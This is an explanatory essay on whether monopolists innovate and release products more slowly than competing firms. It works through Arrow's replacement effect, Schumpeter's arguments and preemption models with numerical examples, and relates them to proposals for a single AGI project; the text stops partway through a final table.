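# Whether monopolists innovate and deploy more slowly than competing firms

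## What is being asked, and what counts as slower

Economists have disagreed for more than eighty years about whether a monopolist develops new products and methods faster or slower than competing firms. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that much technical progress comes from large firms with some power over their markets. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a competitive firm does, because it already earns monopoly profits. Competition authorities face the question when two companies with overlapping research want to merge. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) counts 109 mergers that US agencies challenged between 2000 and 2003, 41 of them partly because of concerns about harm to innovation. More recently, the question has come up in debates about artificial intelligence, where several writers have proposed replacing today's competing AI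 companies with a single project.

Those proposals rely on the intuitive claim that a developer with no rivals has no reason to hurry.

1. Rivals are what make delay costly. A firm that brings out a product six months late loses customers to whoever came first, and some of them never come back. A firm that is alone keeps its customers while they wait.
2. A sole firm gains less from each new product, since many of the buyers would otherwise have bought its old one.
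3. So a sole firm builds and releases new things later than competing firms would.

Even a monopolist has a reason to hurry, so the claim is too strong if taken literally. If its next product would bring in an extra $2 million a month, it gives up $2 million for every month it waits. The question to test is whether a monopolist's reasons to hurry are weaker than those of a firm with competitors, and by how much.

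### Why proposals for a single AI project lean on the claim

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and developers sell the resulting models as a series of versions, each usually more capable than the last. Release means making a version available to customers, through an app or a paid connection to other companies' software. A developer can also keep a finished model for internal use, such as writing code or helping with research on the next version. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes their parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Many of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do essentially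 all the economically useful tasks people do.

OpenAI says in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it worries about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for safety precautions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise says that when one company announces a breakthrough, others respond quickly with their own releases and often cut short their planned safety evaluations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down but cannot, because others would overtake them. The hedge "claim to wish" is sensible because a company that blames its rivals for its own haste benefits from being believed.

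The proposals for a single AI developer are based on the idea that if rivals cause the hurry, removing them should end it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one international body the only legal developer of advanced AI, with a mandate to build models as safely as possible instead of as soon as possible. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same body because it could do its research without getting locked into a race. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that even a short monopoly would be worthwhile because the developer could pause for a few months at a critical point.

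Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) uses the same claim as an argument against a single project. It argues that competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices, so a single project would probably leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI. It also gives reasons to doubt that a single project would end the racing, since teams inside it might race each other and China might speed up in response. Regulation could also calm a race between several companies without merging them.

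*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative estimate of the effect. It models the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves their joint interest. But the 18 months comes from a published scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the commercial contest so that competing laboratories choose the research effort assumed for that scenario. The model therefore indicates how much development might slow if competition explains the pace, but it is not independent evidence that competition does explain it.

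Another difficulty is that these projects would differ from today's companies in more than their lack of rivals. MAGIC would go slowly because its founders had told it to. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a public-private partnership that might reduce four frontier projects to one, and its proponents accept that it would be more bureaucratic than the market. Orders and bureaucracy can slow an organisation down whether or not it has competitors, and the economics of monopoly explains little about either. Development can also go slowly with many developers. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

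### Four different speeds

"Slower" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

*Research effort* is how much money and labour a firm puts into looking for something new. A vacuum-cleaner maker that moves ten more engineers onto the search for a quieter motor has raised its research effort, whether or not they find one. *Invention* happens when the new thing first works, as when the quieter motor first runs on a test bench. *Release* happens when customers can first buy it. A maker with unsold stock of the old model may hold the new one back until that stock has gone. *Adoption* is a firm's first use of a technology that already exists, as when a supermarket installs self-checkout tills years after its neighbours did.

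A firm can be quick at one of these and slow at another. *What spurs innovation?* (Clement, 2008) describes a monopolist that patents a new technology to keep a rival out and then never uses it, so it invents quickly but releases nothing. Large laboratories have sometimes invented things that other firms took to market. Gilbert traces a line of semiconductor companies from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, through Shockley Semiconductor and Fairchild to Intel and AMD. He asks whether the competitive firms at the end of such a line promoted innovation or mainly exploited ideas that originated at a giant firm.

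Adoption also has costs. Clement gives the example of Boeing, which switched to a new production plan for its 787 airliner, with suppliers preassembling large sections of the aircraft. The suppliers fell behind, and Boeing had to delay deliveries scheduled for late 2008. A firm with high margins loses more from that sort of disruption than a firm with low margins. Much of what follows on invention comes from Gilbert's survey, which deliberately excludes adoption, so its conclusions do not carry over to adoption.

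In AI, the speeds of invention and release can conflict. Gan notes that serving customers, improving capabilities and doing safety research all use the same chips. A developer with no competitors could therefore serve fewer customers and use the spare chips for research, which would make it slower to release and faster to invent. The plan in Forethought's 2026 note involves a similar trade-off over time. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. The note accepts this drawback in exchange for a lead long enough to stop and start later. Whether such a project counts as "slower" would therefore depend on the year.

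### Secure and threatened monopolists

A *secure monopolist* is a sole seller that no entrant can displace, whatever it does. A town's water company is close to this. A *threatened monopolist* is a sole seller that will face a rival if someone else gets the innovation first, like the only cinema in a town where a national chain is considering an empty site.

The distinction matters because of how economists define the incentive to innovate. Gilbert defines it as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Suppose a sole seller earns 100 a year and a new product would raise that to 120. If the firm is secure, doing nothing leaves it with 100, so the innovation is worth 20. If it is threatened, doing nothing might let a rival in and cut its profit to 40, in which case the same innovation is worth 80. The product and the firm's present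 market share are the same in both cases. For the threatened firm, delay is costly again and the gain from innovating is large, so both premises of the claim weaken even though the firm currently has no competitor.

Arrow's result concerns the secure kind of monopolist. Shapiro (2012) uses the phrase "secure monopolist" when restating it in *Competition and Innovation*. *Product Innovation Incentives* explains the phrase as a monopolist "unconcerned with preemption". It adds that Arrow's ranking, which he derived for inventions that lower production costs, can reverse for new products even when the monopolist is secure. The threatened kind entered the debate in 1982, when, according to Clement, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery objected that Arrow had assumed entry to be "blockaded". It matters a lot which kind a sole AI developer would be. Finke assumes that American models are around seven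 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American project that absorbed all its domestic competitors would then be alone at the frontier but still have Chinese developers close behind it.

### Measuring competition

The simplest measure is the number of firms, but it ignores their size. Measures of concentration take size into account. One is the combined market share of the four largest firms. Another, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. A market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000, one split 90 to 10 scores 8,200, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The Lerner index is based on prices instead. It is price minus marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), divided by price, so a product with a price of $10 and a marginal cost of $6 scores 0.4. Under perfect competition the index would be zero.

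Gilbert calls concentration a "highly imperfect" stand-in for competition, and Shapiro explains why it is especially misleading in studies of innovation. A firm that wins a fierce contest to innovate may end up with most of the market, and an economist who later sees high concentration alongside a burst of innovation may conclude that monopoly produced the innovation. Large research costs also limit how many firms a market can support, so technology partly determines concentration. The Lerner index can mislead in a similar way, since a high margin may be the reward for a recent invention. It also requires marginal cost, which firms rarely publish, so researchers often use accounting profits instead. None of these measures includes rivals that have not yet entered, so they cannot distinguish a monopolist threatened by entry from a secure one.

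Theoretical models add another source of confusion because they define "more competition" differently. Shapiro shows that in some models it means that firms' products are closer substitutes, while in others it means that imitators can copy an innovator more completely. A result such as "more competition discourages innovation" may then mean only that people invest less in what others can quickly copy, which is unsurprising. Shapiro argues that such a result should be described as one about imitation. We can infer very little from it about what happens when the number of independent developers falls from three to one and the protection of inventions stays the same.

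### Measuring innovation

Figures for research and development (R&D) spending are widely available for large companies, but they measure effort, not results. In an example from Gilbert, a dominant firm and eight potential competitors are equally good at research, and the dominant firm spends twice as much as each of the others. It accounts for a fifth of the total effort, so it has only a 20 percent chance of making the next discovery. Spending totals can also mislead in the other direction, because when two firms pay to solve the same problem, the work is counted twice.

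Patents come closer to measuring invention, and they carry dates, but many inventions are never patented. Matt Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* reviews studies that look for patents matching the entries or winners in innovation prize competitions. They generally find matches for only 10 to 30 percent of the inventions. The major exception is a Japanese study in which nearly all the winners had patents. These shares are probably underestimates, because matching misses some patents, but Clancy is fairly sure that fewer than half of all inventions get a patent. The share also varies a great deal between sectors, which makes it risky to compare industries by their patents. Patent counts also give a monopolist's shelved patent the same weight as one that led to a product.

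Some studies measure product quality directly, such as a processor's speed or an AI model's score on a standard test. These measures are closer to what buyers care about, but someone has to decide which qualities to count and how much weight to give each. They also cover only what firms have chosen to sell, so a company that holds back its best work looks less inventive than it is.

Release dates are the most direct evidence of whether a monopolist makes its customers wait. On their own, they can't distinguish slow invention from the delayed release of a finished product, because firms seldom disclose when a product was ready. Unless researchers adjust for quality, a trivial update also counts as much as a major advance. The gap between readiness and release is especially hard for outsiders to see with AI models, since a developer can use a finished model internally long before customers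 hear of it.

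## Arrow's argument: a monopolist's new profits replace old ones

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow argues that markets pay for too little research. Research is risky, its results leak to people who have not paid for them, and charging for the results keeps some people from using them. In a few pages of the paper, he asks whether monopoly makes the shortfall worse. He proves that an invention that lowers production costs is worth less to a secure monopolist than to an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. The invention's potential value to society is higher than its value to either of them.

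### A small invention

Suppose demand follows P = 100 - Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, so 20 units sell at a price of 80 and 40 units at a price of 60. Each unit costs 60 to make, and an invention would cut that to 40. The profits below are totals over the life of the invention, before subtracting research costs.

To sell one more unit, a monopolist has to lower its price on all the others, so it stops well short of the competitive output. With this demand, its most profitable output is half the difference between 100 and its unit cost. At a cost of 60, it sells 20 units at 80 and earns 20 on each, for a profit of 400. At a cost of 40, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 30 on each, for a profit of 900. The invention is worth 900 - 400 = 500 to it.

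In a competitive industry, many firms make the same product and competition keeps the price at their cost of 60, so they sell 40 units and make no profit. An inventor with a patent can charge these firms a royalty on every unit. The inventor would like to raise the price to 70, as the monopolist does, but any firm can go back to the old method and sell at 60, so the firms will pay a royalty of at most 20 per unit. The price stays at 60, sales stay at 40 units, and the inventor collects 800.

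A planner would sell the product at cost and count the whole benefit to buyers, which is the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay. At a price of 60 that benefit is half of 40 × 40, or 800. At a price of 40 it is half of 60 × 60, or 1,800, so society gains 1,000. The inventor gains 200 less than society because 20 potential buyers, who would pay between 40 and 60, still don't get the product.

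If the research costs 600, an inventor in the competitive industry will do it, but the monopolist won't. If it costs 900, neither will, although society would gain from it.

Arrow's comparison leaves out timing, but it implies that the monopolist would innovate later than the inventor if research gets cheaper over time. If the research would cost 900 today and 100 less each year, the inventor could break even after one year and the monopolist only after four. A secure monopolist might wait even longer, since nobody else will make the invention first.

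### A drastic invention

Now suppose the invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 10. The monopolist would sell 45 units at 55 and earn 2,025, which is 1,625 more than before. The inventor in the competitive industry can set a royalty of 45, which makes the price 55. Since that is below the old cost of 60, no firm wants to go back to the old method. The inventor collects the same 2,025 and had no earlier profit to lose. Society could gain 3,250, which is 4,050 (half of 90 × 90) minus the original 800.

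Economists call such an innovation drastic because its owner can charge the full monopoly price regardless of the old technology. In this example, any invention that brings the cost below 20 is drastic, because the monopoly price at a cost of 20 is exactly 60. The table adds a very small invention for comparison.

| Gain to | Cost falls from 60 to 59 | Cost falls from 60 to 40 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
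|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 20.25 | 500 | 1,625 |
| Inventor in a competitive industry | 40 | 800 | 2,025 |
| Society | 40.5 | 1,000 | 3,250 |

### Why the ranking holds

With a drastic invention, the monopolist and the inventor end up with the same new profit, but the monopolist gives up the 400 it was already earning. Gilbert credits the economist Jean Tirole with naming this the replacement effect. Its size depends on how much new sales displace old ones, which economists have since estimated for hard disks and AI models.

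The result is less obvious for the smaller invention, because the monopolist ends up with a profit of 900 and the inventor with only 800. The monopolist earns more because it also owns the old method, so nobody can use that method to undercut it. Arrow proves that the inventor still gains more from the invention by comparing their outputs. The monopolist saves 20 on each of the 20 units it already makes, which is worth 400. It also sells ten more units, but these add only 100 because it has to cut its price to sell them, so its total gain is 500. Even if it gained the full saving of 20 on all 30 units, it would gain only 600, while the inventor earns 20 on each of 40 units, or 800. When an invention is not drastic, the monopolist's new output is always below the competitive output, so the inventor always gains more.

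Arrow also shows that the gap between the inventor's gain and the monopolist's grows with the size of the invention until the invention becomes drastic, and then stays equal to the old monopoly profit, here 400. But the ratio of the two gains falls. The inventor gains almost twice as much as the monopolist from the tiny improvement, 1.6 times as much from the medium one and about 1.25 times as much from the drastic one. Monopoly therefore causes the largest proportional loss of incentive for small improvements.

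### How much depends on the patent

The proof requires several assumptions. The monopolist is secure, and no other firm in its market can invent. The inventor in the competitive industry has perfect patent protection and collects a royalty on every unit. The product is uniform, and the invention lowers its cost without changing it. Firms switch to the new method without any cost or lost output.

Arrow defined monopoly by barriers that keep other firms out. He said that a temporary monopoly should count as closer to competition if new firms can enter with their own inventions.

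Arrow also conceded that a monopolist may be better at keeping the value of what it invents. Earlier in the paper, he explains why inventors generally struggle to do this: using an invention reveals part of it, employees move between firms, and the boundaries of an idea are hard to define in law. A secure monopolist has less to fear from leaks because it has no rivals to copy it. In the example, the inventor's advantage disappears if leaks leave it with less than 62.5 percent of its royalties from the medium invention (500 out of 800). For the drastic invention, the threshold is about 80 percent (1,625 out of 2,025). Weak protection therefore reverses the ranking more easily for large inventions than for small ones.

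Gilbert cites several studies finding that patents offer little protection in many industries, which makes imitation a serious problem for Arrow's argument. Inventors do have other defences, though. They can keep a method secret, or imitators may need expensive equipment to use it. A rival may also decide not to repeat the research if it expects competition between two owners of the new method to wipe out the profit.

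Arrow's competitive industry is unusual in that firms compete fiercely before the invention, but the new method has a single owner afterwards. Competition before an invention strengthens the incentive to innovate because a firm has less existing profit to lose, while competition afterwards weakens it by reducing the profit the firm can expect from the invention. In *Product Market Competition and Innovation*, Zhiqi Chen finds no robust overall relationship between competition and the incentive to innovate in the theoretical literature, but argues that separating these two periods reconciles many of the seemingly contradictory results.

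### Demsetz's objection about output

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz objected that Arrow had failed to separate the effect of monopoly on the incentive to invent from the fact that monopolists sell less. A small market offers less reward for cutting costs than a large one, whoever supplies it. On his view, a fair test would compare a monopoly with a competitive industry of the same size.

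If its demand is halved, the competitive industry sells 20 units at a price of 60, matching the monopolist's output. An inventor who cuts the cost to 40 then collects 20 on each unit, or 400 in total, while the monopolist still gains 500. For the drastic invention, the inventor collects about 1,013 and the monopolist gains 1,625. The monopolist now gains more than the inventor in both cases, reversing the earlier ranking.

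Demsetz also accused Arrow of taking a "Nirvana approach", as Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* recounts. He meant that Arrow judged real markets against an ideal that no real institution achieves. This criticism applies to the planner's 1,000, since an actual government would have to find the right research projects and pay for them, but it does not affect the comparison between the monopolist and the inventor.

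The objection about output is right about causes, but it does little to defend monopoly. When competing firms merge into one, the potential buyers stay the same and output falls. The merger causes that fall, so anyone asking whether the merged firm will innovate less should count it. Adjusting for output instead compares two industries that happened to be the same size.

Demsetz does help show what Arrow's result depends on. Suppose 40 buyers each want one unit and will pay any price up to 80, so a monopolist has no reason to sell less than competing firms would. It earns 800 at a cost of 60 and 1,600 at a cost of 40. Its gain is 800, the same amount the inventor in a competitive industry would collect. This monopolist gives up twice as much old profit as the one in the first example, yet its incentive is just as strong as the inventor's. So for inventions that are not drastic, the popular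 argument that monopolists innovate less because they already have profits to protect is incomplete. The monopolist must also be selling less than competing firms would. The economist Thomas Holmes makes the same point in Clement, where he says the difference between monopoly and competition disappears if buyers do not respond to price.

### New products that sell alongside old ones

Many innovations are new products, and a firm may keep selling its old product alongside the new one. Total output then no longer determines whether a monopolist or a competitive firm gains more from innovating, because profits also depend on both prices and on how buyers divide between the two products. This is why Yongmin Chen and Marius Schwartz found in *Product Innovation Incentives* that the ranking can reverse.

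In a rough version of their model, a hundred people buy breakfast cereal, and their tastes range evenly from plain to sweet. Each would pay 30 for a cereal that exactly matches their taste and less for a worse match, down to 20 when the person and the cereal are at opposite ends of the scale. Production costs nothing. A monopolist with only a plain cereal charges 20, so that even the person who likes sweet cereal most buys it, and earns 2,000. The table applies Chen and Schwartz's formulas to these numbers to compare the monopolist's gain from adding a sweet cereal with what a newcomer would earn by selling it in competition with the plain one.

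| Value of the sweet cereal compared with the plain one | Monopolist's gain | Newcomer's gain, facing one seller of plain cereal | Newcomer's gain, facing many sellers of plain cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 less | 80 | 180 | 0 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 125 |
| 12 more | 1,280 | 980 | 605 |

The bottom row shows the reversal most clearly. The monopolist raises the price of its plain cereal from 20 to 28 and sells the sweet one to 80 people at 34. If a newcomer sold the sweet cereal instead, the separate seller of plain cereal would cut its price to 6. The newcomer could then charge only 14 and would win 70 customers. By adding the sweet cereal, the monopolist loses 1,440 of its profit on the plain one. Chen and Schwartz call this loss the diversion effect. But the monopolist earns 1,740 more on the sweet cereal than the newcomer would, because it controls both prices. They call this gain the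 coordination effect, and here it is larger than the diversion effect.

For that to happen, people who find the old product too expensive have to switch to the new one instead of buying neither. The cereal monopolist can raise the price of plain cereal because the buyers who give it up switch to the firm's new cereal. Chen and Schwartz also analyze a more conventional demand system, in which a higher price for the old product would reduce total sales. In that case, the monopolist does not change the old price, and it gains exactly as much from the new product as a newcomer facing many sellers of the old product, but less than a newcomer facing a single seller.

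Cereals differ in taste, but buyers of many other products agree on which is better and differ only in how much they will pay for it. *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) studies this case, building on a 1998 model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey. If the new product is better, a monopolist that raised the price of the old one would simply lose its poorer customers. The monopolist gains as much from the new product as a newcomer facing many sellers of the old product, and less than a newcomer facing a single seller. Gilbert cites the 1998 model as showing that a monopolist can gain more than a new competitor. Chen and Schwartz read its main result as a tie that small changes in buyers' preferences can break in either direction.

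The result is different for a cheaper, lower-quality product, such as Moresi and Schwartz's examples of disposable cameras and budget smartphones. A monopolist that adds one can raise the price of its premium product, and customers who won't pay the higher price switch to the budget version. If everyone buys one product or the other, and willingness to pay for quality varies evenly among buyers, the monopolist gains two and a quarter times as much as a newcomer facing a single seller of the premium product. If some people buy neither, the monopolist may gain more or less than a newcomer facing many sellers, depending on how many buyers care a lot about quality.

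This narrows the exception considerably. A monopolist may well be quicker than competing firms to add a new flavour or a budget model, but the case for this is much weaker when each new version is simply better than the last, as with successive generations of a processor. Gilbert explains that Arrow's ranking holds again when a new product makes the old one worthless to its owner, because the monopolist then has no second price to coordinate.

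The reversal also depends on how firms sell. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Wickelgren studies products that appeal to different tastes and whose buyers negotiate prices individually. In this setting, competition can strengthen the incentive to invest, and monopoly produces better overall results only under quite restrictive conditions.

Customers do not necessarily benefit when a monopolist introduces more products. In the cereal example, the price rises from 20 to 28 for those who keep buying the plain variety. Consumers are worse off under monopoly in all the cases Moresi and Schwartz analyse, even when only a monopolist would have introduced the product. Chen and Schwartz also warn against reading their result as an argument for monopoly, since their model ignores problems such as slack management.

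### The cost of changing over

In Arrow's model, firms adopt a new method without disruption. Real firms have to retrain staff, rebuild production lines and find the faults in new software, and they often produce less in the meantime. Clement's examples include General Motors' factory robots and the baggage system at Denver airport. In *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) count the profit forgone on the lost output as part of the cost of adoption, so this cost rises with the firm's profit margin.

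Sales lost while switching to a new method can weaken a monopolist's incentive to adopt it even where Arrow's mechanism does not. In the example with 40 buyers who will pay any price up to 80, the monopolist and the competitive inventor both gained 800. If whoever adopts the method loses ten sales before the savings begin, the monopolist, which was earning 20 on each unit, loses 200, and its gain falls to 600. A competitive firm was selling at cost, so it loses no profit on those ten sales and still gains 800. The monopolist then has the weaker incentive, although it sells as much as the competitive industry.

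This also allows for degrees of monopoly. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz represent market power as something like a tariff, which lets a protected firm charge its rivals' cost plus the tariff. More protection makes it more expensive to stop and change, because the firm gives up more on each lost sale. The ten lost sales would cost the firm 50 with a tariff of 5, and 200 with a tariff of 20.

The size of the disruption also matters. If the unit cost rises from 60 to 65 during the changeover, a firm selling at 80 keeps producing and earns 5 less per unit. It would also earn 5 less per unit if it could charge 90, so extra market power adds nothing to the cost of changing. If the unit cost rises above the selling price, the firm does better to stop producing, and it then loses its entire margin. According to Clement, a monopolist that fears an entrant keeps its reasons to innovate first when the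 disruption is small, but a large enough disruption can weaken even that monopolist's incentive.

The theory is most convincing when the missing sales are permanently lost, as when an airline cancels flights. If buyers wait instead, the monopolist loses much less. At an interest rate of 10 percent, receiving a margin of 20 a year late costs it only about 2. A monopolist's customers are also more likely to wait, since they have no other seller. Competing firms in real markets usually earn some margin, and they may permanently lose customers who leave during a botched changeover, so disruption could sometimes cost them more than it costs a monopolist.

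The theory also fits new production methods better than new products. A steelworks that replaces its furnaces has to stop using the old ones, but a cereal company can often add a second variety while still making the first. Changeover costs therefore strengthen Arrow's conclusion about cheaper ways of making the same product, the case he originally applied it to, but do much less to remove the advantage a monopolist can have in adding new varieties.

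## Schumpeter's argument, and the monopolist that fears an entrant

Arrow's monopolist keeps its market whatever it does. Joseph Schumpeter, writing twenty years earlier in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), considers such firms extremely rare. He counts a single seller as a true monopolist only if its market is closed both to newcomers and to makers of similar products, and he says such a position can hardly last without government backing. The firms he defends are large companies with some power over their markets, and the few that have no rivals must still worry that one will appear.

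### What Schumpeter claimed

"Creative destruction" is Schumpeter's term for the way new products and methods keep ruining the firms that depend on old ones, as department stores and mail-order houses did to small shops. He considers this kind of competition far more important than price-cutting among sellers of the same thing. He therefore thinks an economist who sees a firm's high prices and idle capacity at a single moment can easily misjudge it. Just as cars can go faster because they have brakes, the firm may have risked a large investment only because it had some protection.

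One of Schumpeter's examples is the Aluminum Company of America, which was the only seller from 1890 to 1929. In that time the price of its aluminum fell by about 91 percent relative to prices in general, and its output rose from 30 metric tons a year to 103,400. It had no patent protection after 1909. The example shows that a sole seller can make rapid progress, but not that several sellers would have made less. Schumpeter replies that the company's critics have to assume that many small firms would have been equally good at research. That is fair, but his own argument has to assume that they would have been worse.

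The book makes at least four claims that need separate tests.

Monopoly profits earned before an invention pay for the research behind it. Schumpeter says modern companies set up research departments as soon as they can afford them, and that a monopoly has better financial standing than a small competitor. Shapiro thinks this advantage matters much less now that small firms can raise money from venture capital funds. A monopolist may also have the money but not want to spend it, like the one Arrow describes.

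Large firms get more out of each improvement. A saving of 20 per unit is worth 400 to a firm that makes 20 units and only 40 to a firm that makes two, if neither can grow or license the method to others. Schumpeter's own version is broader and includes better management as well as better methods. This argument also concerns the firm's position before the invention, but it is about size rather than monopoly. A large firm can have large rivals, as in the American car market when Schumpeter wrote, where three carmakers had over 80 percent of sales. Shapiro quotes a survey by Wesley Cohen, which finds that research spending within an industry typically rises in proportion to firm size, while the number of innovations tends to rise more slowly. Large firms therefore seem to get fewer innovations for each dollar they spend on research.

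Schumpeter argues that the prospect of monopoly profits makes invention worthwhile. He calls exceptional profits "baits that lure capital on to untried trails". He notes that about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s made a loss, no profit, or a profit too small to have justified the investment if it had been foreseen. A few huge successes helped to keep the others trying. This argument concerns monopoly after the invention and does not require anyone to have one beforehand. The inventor in Arrow's competitive industry, who holds a perfect patent, is also seeking monopoly profits.

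Schumpeter writes that competition from new products "disciplines before it attacks". Even a sole seller feels the threat of being replaced, and in many cases, though not all, this will eventually make it behave much like a competitive firm. The argument concerns the seller's position before the invention, and it depends on that position being insecure. It also depends on the seller being able to respond. Schumpeter doubts that the threat does much to discipline small shopkeepers, because they could never match a department store's costs.

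Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, explains the disagreement between Arrow and Schumpeter with a distinction Zhiqi Chen also draws: Arrow was concerned with competition before an invention, and Schumpeter with competition after it. That description fits Schumpeter's claim about the prize, but his claims about finance and size are about the period before the invention. Anyone who cites Schumpeter in favour of a merger should say which claim they mean, since a patent can supply the prize without a merger.

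Schumpeter also admits that firms often wait to install new machines. Better machines usually follow, so rebuilding the factory for each one would be wasteful. He argues that a socialist manager would wait too, and he is probably right that some waiting is sensible under any owner. But a secure monopolist, unlike a competing firm, can skip a machine without the risk that a rival will use it.

### A monopolist bidding against an entrant

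In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery worked out how a threat of entry changes a monopolist's incentives. As Gilbert describes the model in his later survey, a monopolist with an old technology competes with a newcomer to patent a new one. Whoever spends more on research gets the patent for certain, so the contest works like an auction. The patent never expires, and it is the newcomer's only way into the market.

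In the market from Arrow's example, demand is P = 100 - Q and the invention cuts the unit cost from 60 to 40. If the newcomer gets the patent, it produces at a cost of 40 while the incumbent still produces at 60. If each then chooses its most profitable output given what the other produces, the newcomer sells about 27 units and the incumbent about 7, at a price of about 67. The newcomer earns 711 and the incumbent 44. If the incumbent gets the patent instead, it remains the only seller and earns 900.

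The newcomer would therefore pay up to 711 for the patent, and the incumbent would pay up to 900 - 44 = 856. The incumbent would pay more because two competing firms earn less between them than a monopolist does. Here they would earn about 756 together, 144 less than the monopolist's 900, and the incumbent can prevent that loss by keeping the newcomer out. This is the preemption motive, which some economists call the efficiency effect.

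The invention is worth 500 to a secure monopolist. It is worth 356 more to a threatened one, because losing the patent to a newcomer would cut its profit from 400 to 44. If the incumbent has to spend 711 to beat the newcomer, it keeps 189 of the 900, less than half of the 400 it earned before, so it would have been better off if nobody could make the invention.

The incumbent invents first to preempt the newcomer, but its timing depends largely on the newcomer's prospects. The invention would therefore arrive later than the figure of 856 might suggest. If we again assume that the research would cost 900 today and 100 less each year, and ignore interest, the incumbent could cover its costs after about five months. But it can wait almost two years, because the newcomer could not break even before then. A secure monopolist would wait four years, and the inventor in Arrow's competitive industry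 would wait one.

Those prospects depend on how the two firms would compete. If they competed on price, the newcomer would sell 40 units at just under 60, earning 800, and the incumbent would earn nothing. The incumbent would still bid more, 900 against 800, but the invention would now arrive after one year, as in Arrow's competitive industry. So a threatened monopolist can be as quick as competing firms if the newcomer expects to earn enough.

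The incumbent may also pay for an invention it will never use. Suppose a new method costs 60 per unit, no better than the old one, but would let a newcomer enter the market. If the newcomer entered, each firm would earn 178, so the incumbent would pay up to 222 for the invention to keep its profit of 400. This explains why the monopolist in Clement's example patents a technology and then shelves it.

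The preemption motive disappears when the invention is drastic. If the new unit cost is 10, whoever wins earns 2,025 and the other firm earns nothing, so both would bid the same amount.

### What the higher bid depends on

Gilbert lists many assumptions behind the argument. The patent has to be the only way into the market, because an incumbent gains little from buying it if the next newcomer can invent around it. The incumbent also has to start as the only firm in the market. Gilbert cites a 1985 result by John Vickers that a newcomer may bid more than any of several incumbents for a small improvement. In the example, a method that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 59 is worth 251 to a sole incumbent and 196 to a newcomer. If two incumbents already share the market, it is worth about 101 to either of them and 116 to a newcomer. An incumbent that keeps the newcomer out then protects the other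 incumbent's profits as well, and neither wants to pay for that.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the newcomer could resell the patent. Suppose the newcomer wins the patent and sells it to the incumbent, and they evenly split the 144 they save by not competing. The newcomer now expects 711 + 72 = 783 from winning. The incumbent's gain from winning also falls to 783, since it could have bought the patent later. However they divide the saving, neither has a reason to bid more than the other, so the firm that is better at research wins. The market still ends up with one seller, but the monopolist need not be the inventor. A competition authority that forbids the sale restores the original result.

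Some evidence suggests that preemption is profitable. Ceccagnoli studied companies that patent substitutes for existing technologies before potential competitors can. He found that this markedly raises the returns to research for incumbents with more market power and for those facing a threat of entry, which fits the theory. But he measured the profitability of a patenting strategy, and a patent that keeps a rival out can be very profitable without bringing anything to market sooner.

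### When nobody knows who will succeed first

Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 with a model in which spending more improves a firm's chances but never guarantees the patent. Each firm has a success rate *h*, which rises as it does more research, and the probability that it makes the discovery within *t* years is 1 - e^(-ht). With a success rate of 0.2 a year, a firm has a 63 percent chance of succeeding within five years and waits five years on average.

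Suppose an incumbent and a challenger each have a success rate of 0.2 a year, so that the first discovery takes two and a half years on average. If the incumbent raises its own rate to 0.3, the average wait falls to two years. When the invention is drastic, the incumbent's old profit ends as soon as either firm succeeds, so its extra effort loses it half a year of that profit on average, on top of what it spends on research. The challenger would win the same prize but has no old profit to lose, so it has the stronger incentive, and Reinganum shows that it invests more. This is Arrow's replacement effect in a market with a real threat of entry.

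The two papers differ in what they assume happens when the incumbent spends less than the newcomer. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, an incumbent that spends even slightly less loses the patent for certain, so it must either own the invention or face a rival that does. In Reinganum's model, an incumbent that spends less may also keep its old profits for a while because nobody has succeeded yet. According to Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Gilbert and Newbery had argued informally that their conclusion would hold under uncertainty, but she found the opposite. In her model the incumbent invests less than the challenger and gets the patent less than half the time.

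A simpler calculation connects these results to Arrow's. Suppose that if the incumbent does not get the invention, either the newcomer gets it, with some probability, or nobody does. The table shows the most that each firm would pay to be sure of getting the invention.

| New unit cost (old cost 60) | Incumbent, no chance of entry | Incumbent, 50% chance of entry | Incumbent, certain entry | Newcomer |
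|---|---|---|---|---|
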